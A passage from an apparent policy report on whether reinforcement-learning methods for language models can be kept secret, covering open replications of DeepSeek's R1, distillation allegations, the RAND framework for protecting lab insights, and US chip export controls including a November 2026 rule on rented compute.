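People also spread knowledge, though this is harder to trace. Three of the DeepSeekMath authors were interns, and all three became core contributors to R1. The R1 paper lists individual contributions. For example, Junxiao Song proposed GRPO and wrote the first version, and Zhibin Gou proposed a change to the limit on how far each update can shift a probability. A competitor could use this list to decide whom to recruit. The paper also marks at least five contributors who had left the team, including Fuli Luo, who later joined the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi to work on its language models. An American deemed-export rule would not apply to a move between two Chinese companies.

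### The first open replications

University groups in the United States, most of them at Berkeley, produced small open reasoning models within weeks of R1's release, and in one case before it. *s1* (2025), from Stanford and elsewhere, cites Sky-T1, whose makers claimed to have matched an early version of o1 for $450. *Through the Valley* (2025) cites DeepScaleR and DeepCoder. *QwenLong-L1* (2025) cites TinyZero, whose makers call it a minimal reproduction of R1-Zero.

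| Project | Date | Parameters | Training | Makers' claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | January 2025 | 32 billion | Fine-tuning on answers from QwQ-32B-Preview | Level with o1-preview, for $450 |
| TinyZero | January 2025 | 3 billion | RL on arithmetic puzzles | R1-Zero's self-checking appears in a small model |
| s1 | January 2025 | 32 billion | Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from a Google model | Above o1-preview on competition mathematics |
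| DeepScaleR | February 2025 | 1.5 billion | RL on a small model distilled from R1 | Above o1-preview on mathematics |
| DeepCoder | April 2025 | 14 billion | RL on a model distilled from R1 | Level with o3-mini on coding |

A model with 1.5 billion parameters can beat o1-preview on competition mathematics and still be far worse at almost everything else, so the claims in the table are narrower than they sound. Calling these projects replications also overstates how much RL they involved. Sky-T1 and s1 used no RL and were instead fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder did use RL, but they started from models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. TinyZero comes closest to an independent test of the method, but it covered only puzzles.

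Much of the progress that people often credit to the published method therefore came from open weights. If DeepSeek had released R1's weights but withheld the paper, Sky-T1 and s1 would have been unaffected, and the DeepScaleR team would still have had its starting point, though it might have needed longer to find a good RL recipe.

### Distillation and the allegations about it

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can pass on the results of RL without revealing how the developer obtained them. DeepSeek took a small base model, with 32 billion parameters, and compared direct RL with distillation from its much stronger R1 model. Direct RL brought the small model to 47.0% on the AIME math exam, while fine-tuning it on examples from the R1 project brought it to 72.6%.

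OpenAI anticipated the problem and showed o1's users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, giving "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* interprets this to mean that OpenAI did not want others to train on reasoning it had invested in. Customers still received the final answers, which are also useful for training, though less so.

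In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation that it suspected came from DeepSeek. It did not publish that evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

The same month, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on network addresses, account metadata and information from other companies. Some of the requests linked to DeepSeek were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others were for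 it to grade answers, which would let a developer use Claude as the scorer in its own RL. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's totals and descriptions without the underlying logs.

DeepSeek has responded most fully to the earlier accusation. According to the R1 paper, the company trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but did not deliberately add such answers in the final phase of pretraining. DeepSeek also told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. These are the company's own claims about its conduct, and they do not address what Anthropic alleged a year later.

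Distillation probably cannot explain R1 by itself. OpenAI did not sell the full text of o1's reasoning, and R1-Zero improved by 62 points on the AIME through RL on answers checked by a program. But text from OpenAI's models on the web may have made the base model a better starting point. In its complaint, Anthropic attributes 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. The 13 million exchanges it attributes to MiniMax would be 16 times the number of examples used for R1.

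A rule on RL research would not affect this channel, because customers who buy a model's answers receive no training method, and a company can sell those answers while keeping all its RL documents secret. Developers have other defences, such as closing suspicious accounts and hiding more of the model's reasoning.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average up to October 2025, and by about four months since January 2026. It combines scores on many benchmarks into one index and measures how long open models take to match a closed model's score on that index. The estimates cover open models from any country, though Chinese developers have made many of the strongest.

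This lag has several causes. If an open developer learned the whole recipe on the day a closed model came out but had half as many chips, a training run that took its competitor two months would take it four, despite knowing everything. Distillation can shorten the lag for a developer that has not discovered the method. Release dates also distort the figure, because a closed developer may use a model internally for months before selling it. A four-month lag therefore does not show that RL secrets last four months. They might last two weeks, or a year if other advantages make up for not knowing them.

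Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further, arguing that AI capabilities spread so quickly that national leads disappear within months. He cites Stanford University's *AI Index*, which found that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The index compared the countries' best models on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. This is good evidence that a lead in products did not last. As evidence about secrecy, it has the same weakness as the open-model lag, since better chips, better data and copied outputs could all have narrowed the gap. A difference in votes also can't be converted directly into a lead in months.

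Caputo expected the shift from pretraining to reasoning to spread advanced AI among many more companies, because the new methods seemed to depend less on enormous training runs. The cheap replications of early 2025 fit that forecast, but the growth of RL budgets since then is evidence against it, because many groups cannot afford to run the recipes at scale.

### Who publishes the research now

Much of the published work on RL methods for language models now comes from outside the United States. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three of the best-known methods, all developed outside the country. GRPO comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, DAPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also in China, and Dr. GRPO from researchers in Singapore.

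The number in the title is the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Dr. GRPO skips that division, so the advantages in the earlier multiplication task become 0.75 and −0.25 instead of 1.73 and −0.58. DAPO keeps the division but discards any task on which all attempts score the same, and it loosens the limit on raising the probability of unlikely tokens. A competent engineer can make any of these changes in a few lines of code after reading the paper.

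These examples are only a selection, and American groups remain prominent. In 2017, OpenAI researchers published proximal policy optimisation, the method that GRPO simplifies. The Berkeley projects appeared at about the same time as the Chinese ones, and Chinese developers read the American work too. *QwenLong-L1*, from Alibaba, cites both TinyZero and DeepScaleR.

An American ban on publishing RL research would therefore leave DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba free to publish, and anyone, including American companies, could still read their work. Chinese developers would lose access to new Berkeley and Stanford papers and whatever American companies still disclose. The ban would have little direct effect on their access to OpenAI's main recipes, which the company already withholds. American universities and start-ups would lose the most, because they would have to stop publishing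 or give up the work, along with the foreign groups that build on their results. Losing that academic work could slow a rival somewhat, but DeepSeek and ByteDance, which published GRPO and DAPO, could continue their own research as before.

All of this depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish. They do so by choice, and the Chinese government could use its export catalogue to stop them. If researchers in both China and the United States stopped publishing, smaller developers everywhere would lose their main source of new methods, and progress would slow well beyond those two countries.

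### Methods that stayed secret for longer

The case of o1 may make secrecy look less effective than it is. OpenAI has never published the algorithm, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek found the same method or a cruder one that was good enough for mathematics. R1 shows that competitors could reach a similar score, but OpenAI's method may have been cheaper to run or easier to extend to other kinds of work, and that advantage could have lasted after the scores matched.

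R1 was also only a partial match. DeepSeek acknowledged that the model could not use search engines or calculators, and that tasks without a reliable scorer, such as writing, remained an open problem. The company had also done little RL on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. In February 2025, within weeks of R1's release, OpenAI launched deep research, which it had trained with RL to search the web and write reports, and it did not publish the training method for that system either. Competitors caught up first on tasks that a program can mark and that need no elaborate environment, because results on those tasks are the easiest to reproduce from a formula and a list of questions.

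The record is also biased, because outsiders learn of a secret method when someone leaks it, rediscovers it or publishes it, so the known cases are mostly ones in which secrecy failed. A secret trick that had saved one laboratory a tenth of its compute for three years would not appear in the literature. Epoch AI's lag estimates would not isolate it either, because they would include any effect it had in the laboratory's overall lead. Still, withholding a paper on o1 did not stop a well-equipped competitor from getting similar results in mathematics in under five months, though that competitor had already worked on the problem for a year and could see that the approach worked.

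## How much working knowledge is missing from the papers, and can it be kept secret?

The GRPO formula fits on one line, but a developer using it must also choose many settings, collect training tasks, coordinate large numbers of chips and notice when a training run is going wrong. Papers leave out much of how to do this. If that knowledge is valuable and hard to rediscover, a government could slow competitors by protecting it, even though the formulas are already public.

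### Five changes to a published method

DeepSeek had reached 47% on the AIME by applying RL directly to a small base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied plain GRPO to the same model and got 30%. They worked mainly at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, so a shortage of skill or chips probably doesn't explain the gap. Other groups had also struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results, and Yu and colleagues suspected that the R1 paper had omitted important details.

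They closed the gap with five changes, which they added one at a time.

| Change | Purpose | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30 |
| Ignore unfinished answers | Stop punishing sound but slow reasoning | 36 |
| Raise one limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | Let unlikely tokens become likely sooner | 38 |
| Penalise great length gradually | Discourage rambling without a sudden cut-off | 41 |
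| Average over tokens instead of answers | Give long answers their full weight | 42 |
| Replace tasks on which all attempts score the same | Keep every batch full of useful tasks | 50 |

Two of the changes concern length. Training cuts off any answer longer than 20,480 tokens, and by default the model is penalized for it, even if the reasoning was sound. Yu and colleagues first left these answers out of the update, then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at the cut-off, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

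The limit in the third row controls how far one batch of answers can push up a token's probability. With the usual setting of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.2%. The limit has no effect on a token at 90%, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. The model therefore settles early on the phrasings it already produces most often and stops producing others. A setting of 0.28 gives unlikely tokens more room. If a token rose by the maximum in ten successive batches, it would go from 1% to 6.2% with a setting of 0.2, and to 11.8% with 0.28.

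Plain GRPO also averages within each answer before it averages across answers. A token in a 10,000-token answer therefore counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer, so training barely penalizes long stretches of gibberish. Averaging over all tokens at once gives each token equal weight.

The largest gain, eight points, came from replacing tasks on which every attempt scored the same. Anyone who understands the formula can work out that such tasks teach the model nothing, but not how much this matters in practice. Yu and colleagues found that the number of tasks the model solved on every attempt kept rising during training, so the useful part of each batch kept shrinking.

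The individual gains are less certain than the total. Yu and colleagues ran the exam 32 times for each score, which reduces the effect of luck in the answers, but they report only one score per change and don't show how much scores vary between repeated training runs. The exam has 30 questions, so the one-point gain from averaging over tokens is less than a third of a question. Adding the changes in a different order might also have altered how much each appeared to contribute. The total gain of 20 points, or six questions, is much harder to attribute to chance.

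Yu and colleagues published their results in March 2025, eight weeks after R1 appeared. So the missing details delayed one well-equipped company by no more than about two months, at least on mathematics.

Some of what they learned is harder to write down as a setting. They report that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences by the end of training, and that modifications they had good reason to expect would work often failed. A rising reward was a poor guide because it often had little to do with accuracy on new problems, so they learned to watch other signs as well, such as the length of the answers and how varied the model's word choices remained. The paper names these signs, but an engineer still needs tacit knowledge, gained from experience, to tell a harmless dip from a failing run.

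### Knowledge that takes a large budget to find

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied what happens to RL recipes as compute grows. The team, which did most of the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours, mainly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. They described each recipe with a curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

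Here $R_0$ is the share of held-out problems that the model solves at the start, and $R_C$ is the share it solves after an amount of compute $C$. The ceiling, $A$, is the share it would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. At three times $C_{\text{mid}}$, for example, a recipe has made 90% of its possible gain if $B$ is 2, but 75% if $B$ is 1.

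The curve shows which recipes learn quickly and which end up better, and these are often different recipes. Larger batches and longer answers looked worse early in training and then overtook the alternatives, so a group that could do only short runs would have picked the wrong settings. Some choices also made training unstable after about 4,000 chip-hours, a problem that a group would have missed if it had stopped earlier.

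One of the most valuable details was using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling on performance from 0.52 to 0.61. Large RL systems use one set of chips to generate attempts and another to update the weights. The two sets run different software, so they round differently and calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so rounding errors affect it.

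The same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best choices into one recipe, called ScaleRL, but it helped again when they applied that recipe to a much larger model. Replacing the DAPO update rule raised the ceiling considerably in an early comparison, but restoring the old rule in the finished recipe left the ceiling about the same. A competitor that learned one such trick might therefore gain a lot or almost nothing, depending on the rest of its system.

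RL was already known for erratic results, which Agarwal and others studied in 2021. Khatri and colleagues cite that work and ran ScaleRL three times to measure the variation, finding a margin of about 0.02 in the ceiling. The gain from the rounding fix is more than four times that margin. But all these figures come from held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so they don't show how much each choice would improve a coding assistant.

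The study took 400,000 chip-hours, 2.7 times as many as DeepSeek reports for training R1, and used newer chips. If its conclusions had stayed secret, a company with 10,000 similar chips could in principle have supplied the chip-hours to repeat it in 40 hours, though the work would have taken longer because some experiments depend on the results of others. A university with 100 chips would have needed about 167 days, using all of its chips. Secrecy about this kind of knowledge therefore delays smaller actors far more than a well-equipped rival.

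### How private knowledge becomes public

Khatri and colleagues built ScaleRL entirely from techniques that others, many of them Chinese companies, had already published. They started from a method similar to DeepSeek's GRPO, with the raised limit from Yu and colleagues. That limit had become a common default within seven months. The rounding fix came from MiniMax, which had also used the update rule that Khatri and colleagues finally chose.

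The knowledge then spread and became easier to acquire. *DAPO* came with its training code and training problems, so readers could run the system instead of rebuilding it from a description. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) now explains ScaleRL and its curve to students and engineers who may never read the original paper.

Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL only with published recipes, so their study doesn't show how much better the private recipes of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google might be.

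### Environments as private property

Both studies used mathematics problems that anyone can obtain. Yu and colleagues collected 17,000 from the web and competition sites and had a language model rewrite them so that every answer was a whole number. One problem originally had the answer 11 − 2√6. The rewritten version states that the answer has the form k − m√n, and the model must give k + m + n, which is 19. A very simple program can then score every attempt without having to recognise all the ways of writing a formula.

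Tasks for office work or large software projects are much harder to collect. Anthropic reportedly considered spending $1 billion on environments, which suggests that a large private collection is expensive to replace, but we can't tell from that figure how much any single environment costs or how much ability it adds.

A collection of thousands of simulated workplaces and their scoring programs is easier to keep secret than a setting such as 0.28, because nobody can memorise it. But an engineer who leaves can still remember how the company makes the workplaces. Secrecy is harder still for a developer that buys environments from outside firms, because those firms know what it is training its models to do.

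### Which parts can a developer protect?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the security of algorithmic secrets among its open research questions, including what governments could do to promote it. The most detailed answer so far is a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. It uses four properties to judge how hard an insight is to protect: its size and complexity, the number of people who need access to it, the form in which it exists, and whether outsiders can detect it. Two further properties affect the insight's value to a thief: its transferability (how easily it works in other models and on other tasks) and its shelf life (how long it remains an advantage).

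The table shows how these properties would apply to the raised limit and to a complete system of generators and trainers if a company had kept both secret.

| Property | Raising the limit to 0.28 | A generator and trainer system |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One number and a sentence of explanation | Possibly tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Everyone who sets up or reviews a run | Many engineers, most of whom need only a part |
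| Form | A settings file, a chat message, a memory | Code, chip settings, logs and the experience of its operators |
| Detection from outside | Almost impossible | Outsiders may guess that it exists but not how it works |
| Transferability | High among methods with the same kind of limit | High for the main ideas, lower for the code |
| Shelf life | Months | Probably longer, because a competitor must build and test its own |

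The short trick is almost impossible to keep secret once a few dozen people use it. The large system is easier to protect as a whole, but its main ideas can also be short. In the version that Khatri and colleagues chose, the generators never wait for the trainers. As soon as the trainers finish an update, the generators receive the new weights and continue the answers they had begun. This keeps the chips busy and reaches the same quality with less compute. An engineer could explain the idea in one conversation. A competitor that heard it would still have to write the software, but would know which design to build.

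### How insights leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their framework on a literature search and the judgements of 20 experts consulted around a workshop in May 2025. They identified 44 ways of stealing insights, 38 of which came from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The six additions include looking over someone's shoulder, questioning employees in casual conversation and recruiting knowledge from former staff. These methods work well for stealing an idea that fits into a few sentences, though they are of little use for stealing a huge weight file.

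The experts considered five classes of attacker, ranging from one person with a few days and up to $1,000 to a state that devotes about 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion to one operation over several years. Even the weakest class could plausibly exploit a careless former employee, a stolen password, a trusting colleague or a badly configured server, because these attacks rely on the defender's mistakes. Researchers are especially easy to draw out in conversation because they are used to discussing technical problems openly and may not realise which detail their employer regards as secret.

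A company can ask departing employees to sign agreements and return their laptops, but it can't remove what they remember, so it can only limit what each person learns in the first place. For this reason, the central principle of the defence proposed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is compartmentalisation, the division of secrets among groups that may not share them freely.

### From need-to-know to sealed buildings

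The framework has five security levels, each meant to stop a different class of attacker. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypting laptops and sharing sensitive results only with the teams that need them. Researchers begin to notice the restrictions at level 3, which should stop criminal groups and most disloyal employees. At that level, the company gives its compartments codewords, records what passes between them, and bans personal devices and removable drives from sensitive work.

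Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading intelligence services. Sensitive production systems have no connection to the internet, and the buildings have no Wi-Fi. Metal shielding blocks radio signals, and noise generators make it harder to eavesdrop through the windows. Two people must be present to open the most sensitive material. Guards may search staff as they leave. Employees need approval for foreign travel, must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and may work remotely only from a few approved offices. The company reviews their papers and social media posts. Developers can't use outside AI coding assistants on sensitive work.

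At level 5, which might withstand a state's highest-priority operations, nobody may do sensitive work remotely or discuss it outside approved rooms. Staff need a government clearance or an equivalent check, and the company may require some of them to live on site. Anyone in one of the most secret compartments belongs to no other compartment. Information moves between compartments on controlled storage devices, with two people handling each transfer.

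Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the effect with a fictional researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel. At level 3, she receives a summary that leaves out the recipe. At level 5, she doesn't know whom to ask, so administrators without technical clearance pass on her request. Two researchers in the other compartment then write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and someone delivers it by hand.

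These levels are expert estimates, not the results of attacks on working laboratories. Experts with an intelligence background mostly considered shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the rooms were worth the money.

### What secrecy costs the laboratory

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the higher levels to slow development and reduce collaboration, but they describe these effects without estimating the delay in months. They list only one of their experts under AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how secrets leak than how much a research team would slow down. The experts largely agreed that strict measures would have significant drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the protection would justify them.

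The delay would depend on how often researchers need answers from another compartment. A project that stays inside one compartment would lose almost no time. But suppose a project runs six ten-day experiments and must wait for an answer from another team after each one. It would take 66 days if each answer takes a day, and 102 days, or 55% longer, if each takes a week.

RL work often crosses the boundaries between compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, as one example, putting methods for running models efficiently in their own compartment. The rounding error in ScaleRL arose between the software that runs a model and the software that trains it. If the two had been in separate compartments, each team could have tested its own part, found nothing wrong and never compared them. A company could avoid this by putting both in one compartment, but then more people would know the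 whole system.

Some security measures could also interfere with experiments. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend planting slightly altered training recipes or settings, so that a leaked copy reveals who leaked it. In RL, changing a setting from 0.2 to 0.28 can affect the result, so a researcher who unknowingly used an altered copy might waste a training run.

AI assistants create a similar conflict. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's software is useful because it connects work from different teams, but it can also reveal one compartment's methods to a user in another. To keep the compartments separate, the company would have to limit what the assistant can read, which would make it less useful.

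The developer that adopts these measures bears all of these burdens. A rival loses whatever it would have learned from leaks, but its own teams can still talk freely. A company has the strongest reason to accept these burdens if its rivals could not soon discover its secrets themselves.

The strictest security levels are harder to justify for RL methods because the methods may be replaced before the security is in place. Level 5 facilities can take years to build and approve, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that companies may need government help with levels 4 and 5. Within seven months of DAPO's publication, Khatri and colleagues had found a more reliable alternative to its update rule. A company that started building now would mainly protect methods it has yet to invent. It would have to protect its existing secrets with the measures at levels 1 to 3, which experts do not expect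 to stop a determined state.

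## Why are chips easier to restrict than knowledge, and does one control the other?

The United States has restricted chips far more than methods. Since October 2022 it has limited the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy, but anyone may still publish the RL methods that run on those chips. One reason is that a government can block the sale of chips much more easily than the spread of ideas. Chip controls might also have some of the same effect as secrecy, if a developer without enough chips can't discover new methods or gets little out of the published ones.

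### A chip and a setting

Many developers have used Nvidia's H100 chip for training. While one company is using an H100 at full capacity, nobody else can use that chip, but every developer in the world can simultaneously use the setting of 0.28 that Yu and colleagues chose for one of GRPO's limits.

Buyers also compete for what the factories can produce. Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, uses the same memory components as the newer B200. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that has argued for tighter chip controls, estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could therefore delay about 75,000 B200s. American buyers would then lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained. IFP assumes that memory makers can't raise their output at all, so the real loss may be smaller. But if the estimate is even partly right, blocking such sales delays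 Chinese developers and leaves more chips for American ones, whereas withholding a method from a rival doesn't give anyone else more of it.

Very few companies can supply advanced chips. Nvidia and AMD design most of those that Washington restricts, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. RL methods, by contrast, have come from Hangzhou, Beijing, Singapore and Berkeley, among other places. Chips have so few suppliers partly because chipmaking know-how spreads slowly. The Chinese company CXMT has begun producing a type of memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that only a fifth of its output is usable. An engineer can try an RL setting on rented chips within days, whereas a factory may need years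 of practice to make a component reliably.

Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide, since they need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity, and they pass through customs. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Smugglers still get many chips through, but an inspector can count the chips in a building and has no comparable way to check whether a training run uses a setting of 0.28.

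A government can't make researchers forget what they have learned, but it can restrict how owners use exported chips, even though it can't easily retrieve them. Under the American rule of November 2026, chips already installed in a foreign data centre may need a new authorisation if the operator starts using them for different customers, according to the National Law Review. This works only on owners who fear American penalties. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that conditions on the chips' use are hard to audit and enforce once the chips are inside China.

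### Chip controls since October 2022

The first rules, in October 2022, restricted both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. A year later, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through affiliates abroad. In December 2024, it expanded its rules on foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

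Chinese developers responded by renting computing time from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand that had bought advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that these countries rose quickly among the top importers of American AI chips. Renting appeared lawful because the customer never received a chip.

In January 2026 the United States loosened the controls by offering case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* lists the conditions. An exporter could ship China at most half as many of a chip as it shipped to American customers, it had to show that the sales would not disrupt American orders, and an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment. IST expected the sales to help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short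 term without weakening China's drive to make its own chips.

China then effectively blocked the imports to push its companies towards domestic chips, and sellers reportedly stockpiled many H200s in Hong Kong. The licences therefore give little evidence about how much faster Chinese developers would have moved with legal access to better hardware.

### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Chinese developers stayed close behind despite the restrictions on chips, which is the main evidence that those restrictions did not also control knowledge. According to Hindustan Times, they had been only around six months behind for some time before the rule of November 2026. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits.

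However, Chinese developers stayed close partly by getting around the controls. Hindustan Times cites an IFP estimate that rented foreign chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. Losing that computing power, almost 45% of the total, without replacing it would make the same work take about 1.8 times as long. The small lag is therefore weak evidence that chips don't matter, because developers were widely evading the controls while the gap narrowed.

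Statements from Chinese companies suggest that a real shortage of computing power would hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that its Hunyuan models would train more slowly and be updated later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to a person with knowledge of the company quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The person added that computing capacity available in China could not make up the difference.

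These are predictions, some of them anonymous, and executives who must explain delays to investors have a reason to blame Washington. The effect of chips is also hard to isolate, as Zhipu, also called Z.ai, shows. The company missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on American developers' defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could cause further delay. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of a delay that month. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs like models three or four times its size. If that is true, better design made up for part of the chip shortage.

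Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* puts China's potential lag at up to nine months, compared with three to six months in September 2026. It attributes the change to both the chip restrictions and the defences against distillation, without separating their effects.

Chinese-made chips could eventually undo some of the delay. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. More than ten Chinese chipmakers supported a new SenseTime model on the day of its release, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. But that model appears to have only 9 billion parameters, and running a small finished model is much easier than training a large one. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects 2027 to show whether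 Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The new rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also covers renting to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Above a fixed threshold, suppliers need a licence to send the chips, and operators need one to start serving these customers with chips they already have.

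The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Tom's Hardware lists the H200 at 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* confirms that the H100 has the same processing performance. Therefore

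$$989.5 \times 16 = 15{,}832 \text{ TPP per chip}, \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

An operator can provide up to 757 H100s without a licence, which news reports round to about 750. The threshold applies to the total that a data centre provides to all the companies concerned, so three Chinese customers with 300 chips each would exceed it. The rule also adds together data centres that work as one system, so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips across them. WilmerHale points out that the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice this amount without a licence.

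757 chips are still enough for useful RL. DeepSeek used 147,000 H800 chip-hours for R1. The H800 has the same processing performance as the H100, so 757 H100s could do that work in about eight days. Pretraining V3, which took 2.664 million chip-hours, would take them about 147 days. A Chinese company that already had a good base model could therefore repeat the best-known RL run of early 2025 without a licence, though recent frontier runs are much larger.

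Data centres that already provided more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and VOA reports that officials will decide case by case. Chip exporters must be able to show who a data centre's customers are and who controls them. If the data centre's operator can't or won't disclose this, officials presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. Even so, one analyst quoted by Hindustan Times thinks middlemen might be able to lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

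The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over remote access. It now maintains that part of the practice was already illegal. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads its existing rules as covering chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including cases where the company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. If a court rejected BIS's new claim of authority, much of the rental market could reopen.

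The rule is aimed at a rival and hardly affects the leading American developers, but it may help or hurt smaller ones. A start-up in Brazil or Malaysia now depends on chips that need a licence to enter the country, unless the buyer has an American parent company. But Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Asia now has more computing for rent than customers want, which could lower prices for developers who aren't Chinese.

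### How many chips does a new idea need?

If new methods required enormous computers, chip controls would also limit who could invent them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the original paper for each to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

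Many of the innovations needed little computation. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer design underlying almost all language models, used about 4 × 10^19 operations on eight chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations because they reorganised a calculation without changing its result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. The ZeRO paper, which introduced a way of dividing training among many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s but did very little computing on them.

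Barnett finds that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible even if a government had limited each developer to eight H100s, or to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that American chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have enough hardware for experiments of that size. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned about the dangers of advanced AI. He would like governments to be able to slow this progress, and he recommends combining limits on compute with other measures.

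However, compute requirements are rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If the trends continue to 2028, Barnett expects a typical innovation to need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, more than the 757 that an overseas data centre is allowed to provide to Chinese customers without a licence.

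Barnett acknowledges that he counted only the experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work showing that an idea still held for large models. He also had no access to the methods of closed developers. These gaps make innovation look as if it took less compute than it did. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully, so they may not need as much compute as past researchers used.

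Most importantly, Barnett left out RL. At the time, developers used much less compute for post-training than for pretraining, and he thought post-training experiments might also need less. He added that this might change as RL budgets grew, and they have since grown.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A method that is cheap to invent may still be worth little to a developer with few chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an improvement by how much compute it saves. If the old method needs compute $C$ to reach some level of performance, and the new one needs only $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$. They tested whether this gain grows with $C$, whereas researchers had often treated it as a fixed number.

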